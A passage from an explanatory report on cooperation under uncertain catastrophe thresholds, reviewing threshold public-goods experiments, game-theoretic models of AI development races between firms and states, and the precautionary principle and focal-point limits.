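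The gap between known and unknown odds is not statistically significant once the analysis controls for first proposals and first-round payments. Controlling for these may hide part of the effect, since ambiguity could itself have lowered both. *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues, 2022), a much larger study, found no effect. It presented 1,500 people, representative of the Spanish population, with a game about protecting a safe from a thief, in which groups of five needed to pay either €5 or €10. Participants who were told that the two amounts were equally likely contributed the same on average as those who were told only that it would be one or the other.

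Many people may have assumed even odds, since there were two possible amounts and no hint that anything was missing, so this is a mild form of ambiguity. Still, neither experiment supports the idea that ambiguity makes people more careful, as Aflaki's model predicts for users who dislike it. Li and colleagues describe a shared-resource experiment by Ahsanuzzaman and others that also goes against the prediction. Players tended to take more when they didn't know the threshold, whether or not they knew the odds.

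### A warning halfway through

An early warning signal should help if it narrows the range enough, but it comes after people have already adapted to greater uncertainty. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this with 240 students and staff of an Australian university. The groups played the ten-round game and made individual pledges as well as group proposals. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest began the game knowing only that it could lie anywhere from $0 to $240. In the sixth round, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed.

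| Threshold | Average group total | Groups reaching $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be $120 | $119 | 90% | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 40% | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 70% | 61% |

Groups that received the narrow warning paid significantly more in the last five rounds than groups that received none. Seven of the ten groups with the warning succeeded, compared with three of the ten without one, but this difference was not statistically significant. If the warning had no effect on success, a difference at least this large would still occur about 18% of the time. The same proportions would have been significant with twenty groups in each condition.

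In the third row, the average total is higher than without a warning, but the chance of escape is slightly lower because the warning has ruled out the low thresholds that a modest effort would have met. A total of $109 would clear about 46% of the thresholds between $0 and $240, but only 35% of those between $84 and $156. A signal can thus reveal that the effort people have already made is less likely to be enough than it seemed, so they have to contribute much more just to keep the same odds.

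Even with the narrow warning, only two groups in ten paid the $132 total, or $22 each, that would have removed all risk. Most seem to have aimed for $120, the middle of the range, which saved each player $2 but left a 50% chance of disaster. The rules made recovery easier than it may be in other settings, since a group could still pay up to $120 after the warning.

Partial information helped even less when players shared a resource. *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024) compared groups that knew only that a threshold existed with groups that also knew a range for it. Across 90 groups of four, both types cooperated about equally well. The earlier difference in information also had no lasting effect once everyone learned the exact location. This is one of the larger laboratory studies, and it suggests that a vague range may be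 hardly more useful than a warning that a threshold exists.

### When uncertainty does less harm

In McBride's theory, an actor contributes when its contribution is likely enough to be decisive, so wider uncertainty can either raise or lower contributions. McBride (2010), *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games*, tested the theory and found only limited support for it. According to Li and colleagues' summary, players didn't maximise their expected earnings given their beliefs about the others, but they contributed more when they thought their contribution was more likely to be decisive. Wider uncertainty hindered the groups in some cases but not in others.

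Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson (2025), in *Cooperation in the face of disaster*, found that uncertainty about the threshold can raise contributions. They ran a repeated game with 884 people in Sweden and the Philippines. In each round, four players with 20 units each chose how much to put into a common pot, which grew by 60% before they shared it equally. In the main versions, each round had a 40% chance of a check on whether the group had put in enough. A group that failed the check lost everything it had earned so far, then kept playing. Players contributed significantly more when the required total could be anything from 50 to 70 than when they knew it was 60, and their totals rose towards 70.

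The same reasoning predicts this result, despite its apparent conflict with Barrett and Dannenberg, because the threshold range was narrow compared with what players stood to lose. Withholding one unit from a total of 70 saves a player 0.6, because 0.4 of each unit contributed comes back through the pot. It also adds a 1 in 21 chance of failing if a check comes, or about a 2% chance of losing all savings once the chance of a check is included. Anyone with more than about 32 units saved should therefore contribute, and players could pass that level within a couple of rounds.

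People also behaved in ways that the calculation doesn't cover. Groups that narrowly failed a check contributed less in the next round, perhaps because they thought another check was unlikely so soon, and then began to contribute more. Groups passed 58% of the checks. Players could learn from a disaster in this game because they could start again afterwards.

Experiments in which people take from a resource give mixed results. In the early ones, by Budescu, Rapoport and colleagues, people requested more when the size of the pool was more uncertain. These experiments used much the same rules as Aflaki's basic model. Dannenberg and colleagues mention one explanation, that people overestimate a pool when they are less sure of its size. Aflaki's model shows that the risk externality can produce the same result without any such mistake.

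Thresholds helped more in a later series of experiments by Lindahl and colleagues, which Li and colleagues review. The resource in these games grows back, but much more slowly if the stock falls below a certain level, and players can talk as much as they like. Groups that faced such a threshold overused the resource less than groups that faced none. They also communicated more effectively, sharing what they knew and committing themselves more firmly. But a threshold made players more willing to agree on a common plan at the start only if it was certain or very likely to exist.

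Fishers in Thailand who played a simplified version were also more likely to reach agreements when they faced a possible threshold, though many groups then took less than they safely could. In a similar experiment with Colombian fishers, groups that were uncertain about the threshold tended to keep larger stocks, but differences between communities sometimes had a larger effect.

These results fit the contrast between Diekert's aquifer and Barrett's climate model, since the fishers start with a healthy stock. But free discussion could explain the difference just as well. In other field experiments with thresholds, players could not communicate and struggled to keep stocks high. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary the starting position independently of whether players can talk.

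### Talk and unequal wealth

Free conversation seems to help more than exchanging numbers. Li and colleagues cite evidence that written messages improve coordination even when the threshold is uncertain. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups, including culturally mixed ones, did better when players could share their feelings and expectations. The messages helped cooperative players keep contributing after their group had fallen behind, which is when many groups give up, but had no effect on committed free riders.

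Groups that talked more also did better in a game where players didn't know what dangers they faced. In *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (Janssen, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2024), groups of five students ran an imaginary settlement on Mars. Each round, they divided their time between maintaining the shared systems and collecting points towards a personal victory, while unforeseeable events such as dust storms caused damage. If the systems failed, nobody won. Surviving groups exchanged more messages and had more members who cared about others' results, but the content of their messages did not explain their success. Talking more may therefore be as much a sign that a group was willing to cooperate as a cause of its survival.

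A formal vote can help or hurt. In an experiment that Li and colleagues describe, players with different costs voted on a nonbinding plan that needed unanimous support. Groups often agreed on the best total and mostly kept to it. Groups that failed to agree did worse than groups that did not vote, perhaps because the failed vote made their disagreement plain.

Inequality makes coordination harder, because an equal payment is no longer the obvious fair share. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the standard game with starting sums from €20 to €60. Both this study and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* found that poorer players contributed disproportionately. Groups can still avoid the catastrophe, because only the total contributed matters, but they then depend on the patience of the players who can least afford to pay.

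Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment that created inequality during the game. For the first three rounds, the software made three players pay the maximum and three pay nothing. When the players took over, the richer half continued to pay much less than the poorer half. Allowing pledges greatly improved the groups' chances of success, because the rich could signal that they would make up the difference, and the poor believed them. In a different design, which Li and colleagues also review, the players' earlier economic gains created the climate risk. Players who had gained more became more willing to cooperate, but those who had gained less became so much less willing that cooperation fell overall.

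### From students to states and firms

Of these results, the success rates generalize least. Most conditions had ten groups, which is enough to detect a collapse in success but not to measure the success rate precisely. If the true success rate with a threshold between 140 and 160 were one in four, all ten groups would still fail about 6% of the time. The broad finding that a known threshold helps people coordinate is much more reliable, since it appeared in Germany and Australia, in single decisions and over ten rounds.

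The experiments don't establish that scientists must locate a real threshold to within 10% either side. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that the necessary precision may lie between 10% and 30%, but note that they can't determine from their results how accurate a real warning must be. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, raising the loss from €15 to €150 would move the dividing line to 158 chips, putting the range from 100 to 200 well inside it. A real catastrophe could be even larger relative to the cost of each further precaution. The experiments that widened the range kept the average loss fixed, so they don't show how much uncertainty actors would tolerate if they had everything to lose.

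It is less clear whether people respond to larger losses as the formula predicts. They paid more in Milinski's game when the loss was more likely, but an experiment by Hasson and others, cited by Li and colleagues, found that the size of the disaster made no significant difference. Laboratory losses are also necessarily small. Barrett and Dannenberg gave each player a separate €20 so that nobody could lose money overall, and a student who loses €15 can earn it back within days.

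The timing of rewards may matter more than money. In another experiment in the review, the rewards of cooperation came after a day, seven weeks or several decades, when most of the benefit would go to other people. Every group in the decades condition missed its target. Most of the other games pay out within the hour, so they leave out long delays, one of the main reasons governments hesitate.

Using students as players is probably a smaller problem. Li and colleagues report that uncertainty about the threshold also undermines cooperation when representatives decide for their groups, as negotiators do for countries. When groups can vote their representatives out, they tend to favour ones who use threats to make others cooperate, and this can raise contributions. Brañas-Garza and colleagues cite a study in which participants in the 2015 Paris climate conference disliked unknown odds on average,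 though the study tested individual choices rather than decisions in a group game.

Experimenters impose the probabilities, and everyone in the laboratory can see the wheel or the bag of balls used to draw the threshold, so players can't persuade themselves that it is further away than the others think. States and firms have to form their own priors, often from evidence that their own experts produce, and a party that wants to continue has a reason to believe the reassuring estimate. The experiments may therefore understate how badly uncertainty damages cooperation. They may also overstate the damage, because most of them give players no means of punishing one another. In some resource experiments, taxes or the threat of sanctions prevented overuse even though the threshold was uncertain.

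These games resemble the situation of firms less closely than that of states, because nearly all of them pay each player according to what they keep, with no extra reward for finishing ahead of the others. The Mars settlement game is the exception. Each surviving group has a single winner, but the players competed for points and a place in the next round of a student tournament.

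## How does a race for advantage change the risk?

In a race, part of the gain from a step comes from being ahead, so an actor who holds back loses position as well as income.

Suppose two firms, A and B, are level and share a prize of 40. If one pulls ahead, it takes the whole prize. The next step creates no value other than the lead. It carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs each firm 100, and the danger depends only on how far the leading firm has gone. The table shows each firm's expected gain or loss compared with both holding back, with A's result first.

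| Risk of 10% | B holds | B steps |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 0, 0 | −30, 10 |
| **A steps** | 10, −30 | −10, −10 |

Each firm does better by stepping, whatever the other does, but both end up 10 worse off than if neither had stepped. Without the prize, neither would step. If the risk is 30%, a lone step gains 20 but adds an expected loss of 30, so a firm that expects its rival to hold will hold too. If it expects its rival to step, it will follow, because it loses 50 on average by holding and 30 by following. Above a risk of 20%, the game changes from a prisoners' dilemma to a coordination game. Once a rival has stepped, following is better than holding at any level of risk, because the second step adds no further risk.

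### Cutting corners to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) were the first to model such a race between AI developers, in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise, everyone suffers a disaster.

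A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it now wins with a less safe AI, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

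s = µ / (en),

or at full safety if µ is at least en. Greater enmity lowers safety because winning matters more. Additional teams lower it because each team is less likely to win anyway, and so has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous. A large µ means that capability counts for more than corner-cutting, which raises safety.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the danger depends on the gap Δ between the two most capable teams. The second team can win only by setting its safety level more than Δ below the leader's. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that the second team would not want to undercut, which is Δ/e, or full safety if the gap is at least e. The winner takes almost no precautions when the top two teams are close in capability.

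The next table applies these formulas, and the one for teams that know only their own capability, with µ set at 2.

| Chance of disaster | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know no capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Each knows only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Each knows everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, but either of the other two conditions can be the riskier one. With two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if they know each other's. Adding teams can also lower the risk if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and the best of five is seldom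 weak.

### Leaders and laggards

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, vary how much a small lead improves the chance of victory, and find that races are usually more dangerous when the improvement is large. States that learn their rivals' capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically reduce safety to win. Overall, public information is less risky than private information unless small leads are highly decisive, so the case against sharing information about capabilities seems strongest for races in which even the smallest lead determines the winner. According to Emery-Xu's summary of the work, a race is also more dangerous when the eventual loser has more effect on safety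 relative to the winner.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that gradually learn about a risky technology and can wait before deploying it. In each period, each state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, a weaker but safer version, or nothing. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without risk, so waiting has a benefit that it lacks in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

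A laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile, stays out unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous with this kind of laggard. But a hostile laggard with a real chance of winning cuts corners because it is unlikely to win otherwise, and this may push the leader to take more risk too. The danger falls if such a laggard catches up.

Safety research can also backfire in this model. In one example, enmity is low and one state starts ahead of the other. If the most powerful version of the technology available to a state has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time it is used, both states can refrain from using it. Below about 17%, both always deploy it. Reducing the chance of disaster per use from 21% to 16% can therefore raise the overall risk. Further reductions lower the overall risk because both states are already always deploying the technology. Stafford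 and colleagues look only at the safest equilibrium in each case, so real rivals might do worse.

People who fall behind may take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people race for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

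Players made unsafe choices about equally often at maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and their general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. Both results went against the preregistered hypotheses. In exploratory analyses, Fernández Domingos and Han found that the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also tended to choose unsafely more often, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Because each player's unsafe choices endangered only that player, the experiment tested how people respond to competition but not how they treat a shared danger. Testing the latter would require a game in which one player's unsafe choices could ruin both.

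### How much of the speed comes from the prize?

A race can make actors hurry even if they don't skimp on precautions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs that each set their speed by choosing what share of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. The model separates the incentive to win the prize from the risk each lab imposes on the others. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so in Gan's main case a later arrival is less dangerous.

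In one scenario, which is not a forecast, racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe on the way. In the same scenario, a common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would extend this period to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 4%.

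That rule amounts to nearly a complete pause. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so halving the research share delays arrival from 18 months to only 22. By Gan's formula, delaying arrival to 69 months requires cutting the share from 50% to about 0.06%.

The contest for the prize and the risk externality both make racing riskier than the common rule. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. If full speed carries only a 25% risk, the contest's share falls to 69% when it is removed first and 44% on average.

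The share of haste attributed to each cause depends heavily on how Gan fits the model. Gan assumes that racing labs choose a research share of 50%, then sets the pull of the prize to whatever strength would make them do so. Gan therefore attributes to the prize all the haste that impatience and the externality don't explain. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of pull would make labs choose 50%.

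Two of Gan's qualitative results seem more reliable. The first is that one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that slows every lab, because its rivals slow only part of the way. The second is that if every lab published its findings immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear all the hazard its research added. Gan acknowledges that real labs publish late and keep some research private.

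### Racing or pacing

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can each advance at any speed from 0 to 1 and can change speed at any time, including in response to each other. The safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

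Racing means both firms advance at full speed forever. Pacing means firms at the safety threshold advance with it at speed g, which carries no risk. If one firm is behind, it catches up at full speed, and the leader waits for it unless the leader would lose too much by waiting.

When both firms race, their profits grow at rate α − β. When both pace, profits grow at only g(α − β). Pacing therefore gives up growth of (1 − g)(α − β) in order to avoid the hazard. Let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits, and suppose that the hazard is a constant λ anywhere above the safety threshold. Starting on the threshold, the value of each course, per unit of current profit, is

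pacing: 1 / [r − g(α − β)]

racing: 1 / [r − (α − β) + λ].

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Below this cutoff, neither firm will pace permanently, because either can guarantee itself more by racing.

The cutoff is higher for a firm whose rival races regardless of what the firm does. If such a firm is in the lead and on the safety threshold, slowing from speed 1 to speed g doesn't slow its rival. The firm therefore gives up growth of (1 − g)α, but it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. Slowing down is worthwhile if λ is above (1 − g)α, and racing in every situation is then no longer an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

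If the hazard increases with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as under the increasing one.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1. The table also uses r = 3.

| Effective hazard | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Stable outcomes |
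|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing, but not racing everywhere |

If time is measured in years, constant hazards of 0.5 and 1 mean a 39% and a 63% chance of disaster per year. The cutoffs are this high because profits in the example respond strongly to capability. If α and β were a tenth as large, the cutoffs would be 0.05 and 0.1, or roughly 5% and 10% per year.

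Below the lower cutoff, both firms prefer racing, so the race is not a failure of coordination between them. This holds even at a hazard of 0.3, which, if constant, brings a 95% chance of disaster within ten years. The firms count only their own lost profits, so an agreement between them would do nothing for everyone else who bears the risk.

Coordination is the problem in the middle range. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is on the safety threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to the leader. If the leader slows but the rival does not, the leader races again once the rival catches up, and slowing is worth 0.340. If the rival slows too, it is worth 0.370. Slowing is therefore better for the leader if the chance that the rival will join in is above about one in six, provided that the leader can see at once what the rival does.

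The firms also have to start pacing in time. Suppose two level firms are already above the safety threshold and face a constant hazard of 0.9. With the numbers above, they will pause only if safety can catch up within about six and a half weeks. In a longer pause, they would lose too much growth and face too much danger before safety caught up, so they keep racing even though both would have preferred to pace from the start.

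Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4. At a constant hazard of 0.45, racing is the only stable outcome when g is 0.5, but when g is 0.8, pacing is stable and racing everywhere is not. More patient firms also pace more readily if the hazard rises with distance, because they care more about the dangerous later stages of a race.

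### Progress that rivals cannot see

Those results assume that each firm sees the other's capability immediately, but AI companies use models internally that outsiders can't see. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider a lag L before a new capability becomes public. In this version, the capability earns profits and creates danger only once it is public.

A firm that secretly abandons pacing advances at speed 1 instead of g. If its rival takes time L to find out, the firm gains a lead of L(1 − g). The rival can then race too, but it can't catch up because both firms have the same top speed. A longer delay before detection makes the lead larger and the threat of retaliation weaker.

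Pacing fails at any lag if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it can hold at any lag if the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, there can be a longest lag at which pacing holds. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, that lag is about seven months. At a hazard of 0.6, it is only about a month, because pacing is barely better than racing to begin with. Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. Outside evaluators who could see unreleased models would in effect shorten the lag. If internal use is dangerous, the case for such access is stronger than the model implies, because a disaster could occur before the rival knew that the race had resumed.

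In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a similar problem, in which two firms approach a threshold whose location nobody knows. The firms advance at the same speed until each stops for good, and the danger depends only on how far the more advanced firm goes. As in Diekert's aquifer, only going further creates new danger, so the risk ends when both firms stop.

In one example, two firms face a hazard that starts at 0.2 and grows by about half with each unit of progress. If they split the market evenly whatever they did, they would stop at a level of about 1.0, after running a 22% risk of disaster. When a more advanced firm wins a larger share, the frontier ends up between 1.9 and 3.5, and the total risk is between 44% and 78%, even though each firm sees immediately when the other stops.

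If each firm learns quickly when its rival stops, the firms always stop eventually, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and do the same. Each would still prefer to stop second. If they learn slowly, a firm that stops falls further behind while the danger continues to grow, so racing until disaster can be an equilibrium.

The outcome also depends on trust. If each firm thinks it too likely that its rival will never stop, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself, so both may wait. Very fast detection removes this problem.

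### Does a worse catastrophe slow the race?

In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the prospect of a worse catastrophe deters nobody, but in the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, it can lead countries to choose a moratorium.

In the preemption model, deployment is safe with probability π, and a safe deployment is worth V. Deploying costs I, and a disaster costs each side D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

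deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D.

The last term of the second line also appears in the first, so it cancels, and an actor goes first whenever πV is greater than I. Suppose that π is 80%, I is 10 and D is 200. Each actor is willing to deploy once V exceeds 12.5, although deployment has a negative expected value until V reaches 62.5. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If D doubles to 400, the top of this range rises to 112.5 but the bottom stays at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the range without delaying deployment.

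In the moratorium model, a country that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and a country that pauses has none. C is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win. With two equally capable countries, a winner-takes-all race, and the paper's lower setting for technological uncertainty, a joint pause is stable if C is at least 1.6, and each country will pause whatever the other does if C is at least 8.9. Between these values, the countries face a coordination game, in which each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.

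A clear lead makes the two actors pause at different values of C. If the frontrunner would win 88% of the time when both follow the same policy, it will pause once C exceeds about 1.4, even if its rival keeps racing. The laggard will keep racing against a paused frontrunner until C reaches about 3.6.

The models differ in whether one actor's restraint lowers the chance of disaster. The preemption model assumes that somebody will deploy at the moment of decision and that both systems are equally safe, so the chance is 20% whether an actor deploys or lets its rival deploy. In the moratorium model, the risk is 15% if both countries race. If one of two equal countries pauses, it still wins 18% of the time, and the risk falls to about 12%. If a frontrunner with a clear lead pauses, the risk falls to under 6%. Each country's choice to race or pause therefore still depends partly on the harm a catastrophe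 would do.

The disaster changes an actor's gain from going ahead by

−D × (chance of disaster if it goes ahead − chance if it holds back).

The following table keeps the 20% risk and the cost of 200 from the preemption example.

| What the actor expects if it holds back | Chance of disaster then | Effect of the disaster on its gain from going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The rival deploys an equally safe system | 20% | 0 |
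| Nobody deploys | 0% | −40 |
| The rival deploys a less safe system | 30% | +20 |

*Strategic Preemption* uses nuclear deterrence to illustrate the middle row. A country that refrains from a first strike keeps the peace, so a more destructive war makes it more reluctant to strike. The bottom row applies to an actor that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. Both sides can believe this, though at most one can be right. Such an actor has a stronger reason to hurry if it expects a worse disaster, and the paper calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium".

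Neither model fits every race. If the rival is days behind and certain to deploy, restraint achieves little and the preemption model is roughly accurate. An actor with a lead of a year or more has much more control over the danger, and would be wrong to treat the disaster as irrelevant. The moratorium model also has assumptions that favor pausing, because a country that pauses stays in the race and any superintelligence it then builds is perfectly safe. If pausing left some risk, or meant giving up the prize, the catastrophe would have to be worse before a pause became attractive.

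### When firms disagree about where safety ends

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms know exactly where the safety threshold is and how the hazard rises above it, and only the timing of disaster is random. In *Racing to Ruin*, nobody knows where disaster lies, but the firms agree on the hazard at every level. Real developers disagree about both where the danger lies and how large the hazard is, so some of the conclusions about pacing may not hold for them.

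One optimistic firm may be enough to end pacing. Suppose the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, as before, and one firm estimates the effective hazard at 0.9 while the other estimates it at 0.4. The more optimistic firm prefers to race even if its rival paces. The other firm then does best by racing too, because its rival will race regardless and its own estimate is below 1. Their average estimate, 0.65, is in the range where pacing could have been stable. This is the unilateralist's curse again, but here the optimist's choice also changes what the more cautious firm should do.

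Honest disagreement about the safety threshold can also look like cheating. If one firm thinks the threshold is at level 5 and the other thinks it is at 6, the second may advance to 6 believing that it is still pacing, while the first sees it racing past the safe level. In these models, pacing can depend on the threat to race after any departure from it, so carrying out that threat would start a race that neither firm wanted. Faster monitoring doesn't help here, because it shows how far the rival has gone but not where the threshold is.

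Uncertainty also makes pacing less attractive to firms that share the same doubts, because they can no longer be sure that pacing is free of risk. If it isn't, they compare its hazard with that of racing. In the example, pacing is better only if the hazard of racing is at least 0.5 higher. If racing has a hazard of 0.9, pacing loses its advantage once its own hazard exceeds 0.4.

Experience settles such disagreements only if the danger is severe. Suppose a firm thinks it equally likely that the frontier is above or below the safety threshold. If the hazard above the threshold is 0.9 a year, a year without a catastrophe lowers the firm's probability that the frontier is above it from 50% to 29%. At a hazard of 0.05, the same year lowers it only to 49%, so two firms that began with different estimates could keep disagreeing for decades.

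## How can actors coordinate before anyone knows where the danger begins?

The precautionary principle is the usual advice for people who have to decide before the evidence is complete, but its weak and strong forms differ greatly. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed on a weak form, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A government can still decide that a measure costs too much.

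The Wingspread Statement, which a meeting of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998, sets out a strong form of the precautionary principle. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Nobody can meet that burden at an unknown threshold, because without a reliable warning signal the only way to prove a level safe is to reach it. The strong form would therefore stop actors from going beyond the levels they had already reached.

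Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, defends a narrower rule. Actors should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad (maximin), but only under four conditions, three of which come from the philosopher John Rawls. The actors must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face alternatives that could lead to results nobody could accept. Gardiner adds that the outcomes considered must be realistic, which rules out far-fetched disasters.

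Suppose the aquifer's users know that 60 units a year are safe and that it yields at most 100. If they have no prior they trust, can live well on 60 units, and could not live without the water, then under Gardiner's rule they should stay at 60. If they know only that 5 units are safe, the rule does not apply, because extra water would then matter a great deal.

### Precaution has risks too

In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that refuses nuclear power may burn more coal, and a regulator who keeps a medicine off the market until its safety is certain lets some patients die. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some of the risks and overlook others. Vivid dangers come to mind easily, while few people notice a benefit they never receive.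 He accepts the weak form and a narrow principle against catastrophes that takes costs into account.

Gardiner's conditions answer part of this objection. The rule doesn't apply if the lost benefits are vital, so it can't forbid everything. But this means it gives no guidance in some of the hardest cases. Steel (2015), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, instead requires consistency, which rules out a precaution if the standard used to justify it would also forbid it. If a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe is enough to stop a technology, an equal chance that stopping it leads to catastrophe is enough to reject stopping it. Actors then have to look for a measure that the standard allows, such as going more slowly.

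The sizes of the harms and probabilities often matter more than the wording of the precautionary principle. Suppose a five-year delay leads to five million deaths, and the catastrophe would kill eight billion people. Counting only people alive now, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 1,600. But if another actor takes the step on schedule, the delay doesn't lower that chance, and the cautious actor only falls behind. Even actors who all accept the precautionary principle therefore need a reason to expect restraint from one another.

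### A line short of the danger

People who need to coordinate often settle on whatever stands out, such as a river or a round number. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and such choices are still called focal points. A conventional line serves as a focal point when the threshold is unknown. It gives actors a place to stop even though nobody can show that the danger begins there.

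Suppose two firms think the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between levels 5 and 8, and each would lose 15 if either crossed it. Moving from 5 to 5.1 gains a firm 1 and adds a one in thirty chance of catastrophe, an expected loss of 0.5, so the risk deters neither firm. Now suppose they have agreed to stop at 5, the agreement is worth 10 to each, and each will treat any move beyond 5 as ending it. The same move now brings an expected loss of about 10.5. The chance of catastrophe is the same, but the other firm's reaction creates a known point beyond which even a small move brings a large loss, which the uncertain threshold does not. If the firms would rather race than stop together, they lose nothing when the agreement ends, so it doesn't deter them.

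The best-known line of this kind is the goal of keeping global warming below 2 °C. William Nordhaus, another economist, suggested it in the 1970s as a rough guide, because more warming would take the climate outside its range over the past few hundred thousand years. European ministers adopted it in 1996, and in the Paris Agreement of 2015 governments promised to stay "well below" it. Knutti and colleagues (2016), in *A Scientific Critique of the Two-Degree Climate Change Target*, point out that no scientific assessment had shown 2 °C to be safe, and that choosing a limit involves a value judgement. The target can still serve as a focal point. A more serious weakness is that it limits the warming all countries cause together, so no single country can be caught crossing it and the others have no breach to react to.

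Rockström and colleagues (2009), in *A Safe Operating Space for Humanity*, proposed "planetary boundaries" for nine processes, including climate change and the loss of species, but put figures on only seven. They set each figure at the cautious end of the range in which the danger might lie. For carbon dioxide, that range was 350 to 550 parts per million, so they set the boundary at 350. The air already held 387, so actors could use the boundary to see that they should lower the concentration, but not to decide where to stop raising it.

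When parties disagree about where the danger begins, they bargain over where to set the limit. A firm that places the threshold between 8 and 12 sees only a loss in stopping at 5 and will press for 8. If the limit moves once, each side has less reason to believe that it will hold the next time. An obvious compromise may also be unsafe. Most groups in Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment aimed for the middle of the range of possible thresholds, which left them with an even chance of disaster.

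### Making restraint pay

A penalty can restrain even actors who don't fear the threshold. In the earlier example of ten actors, a step gains 10 and carries a 2% risk of losing 100, so a self-interested actor comes out 8 ahead on average. A penalty of 9 stops that actor, but not one who believes the risk is zero. A penalty of 11 exceeds the gain from the step, so it stops everyone, whatever they believe about the threshold.

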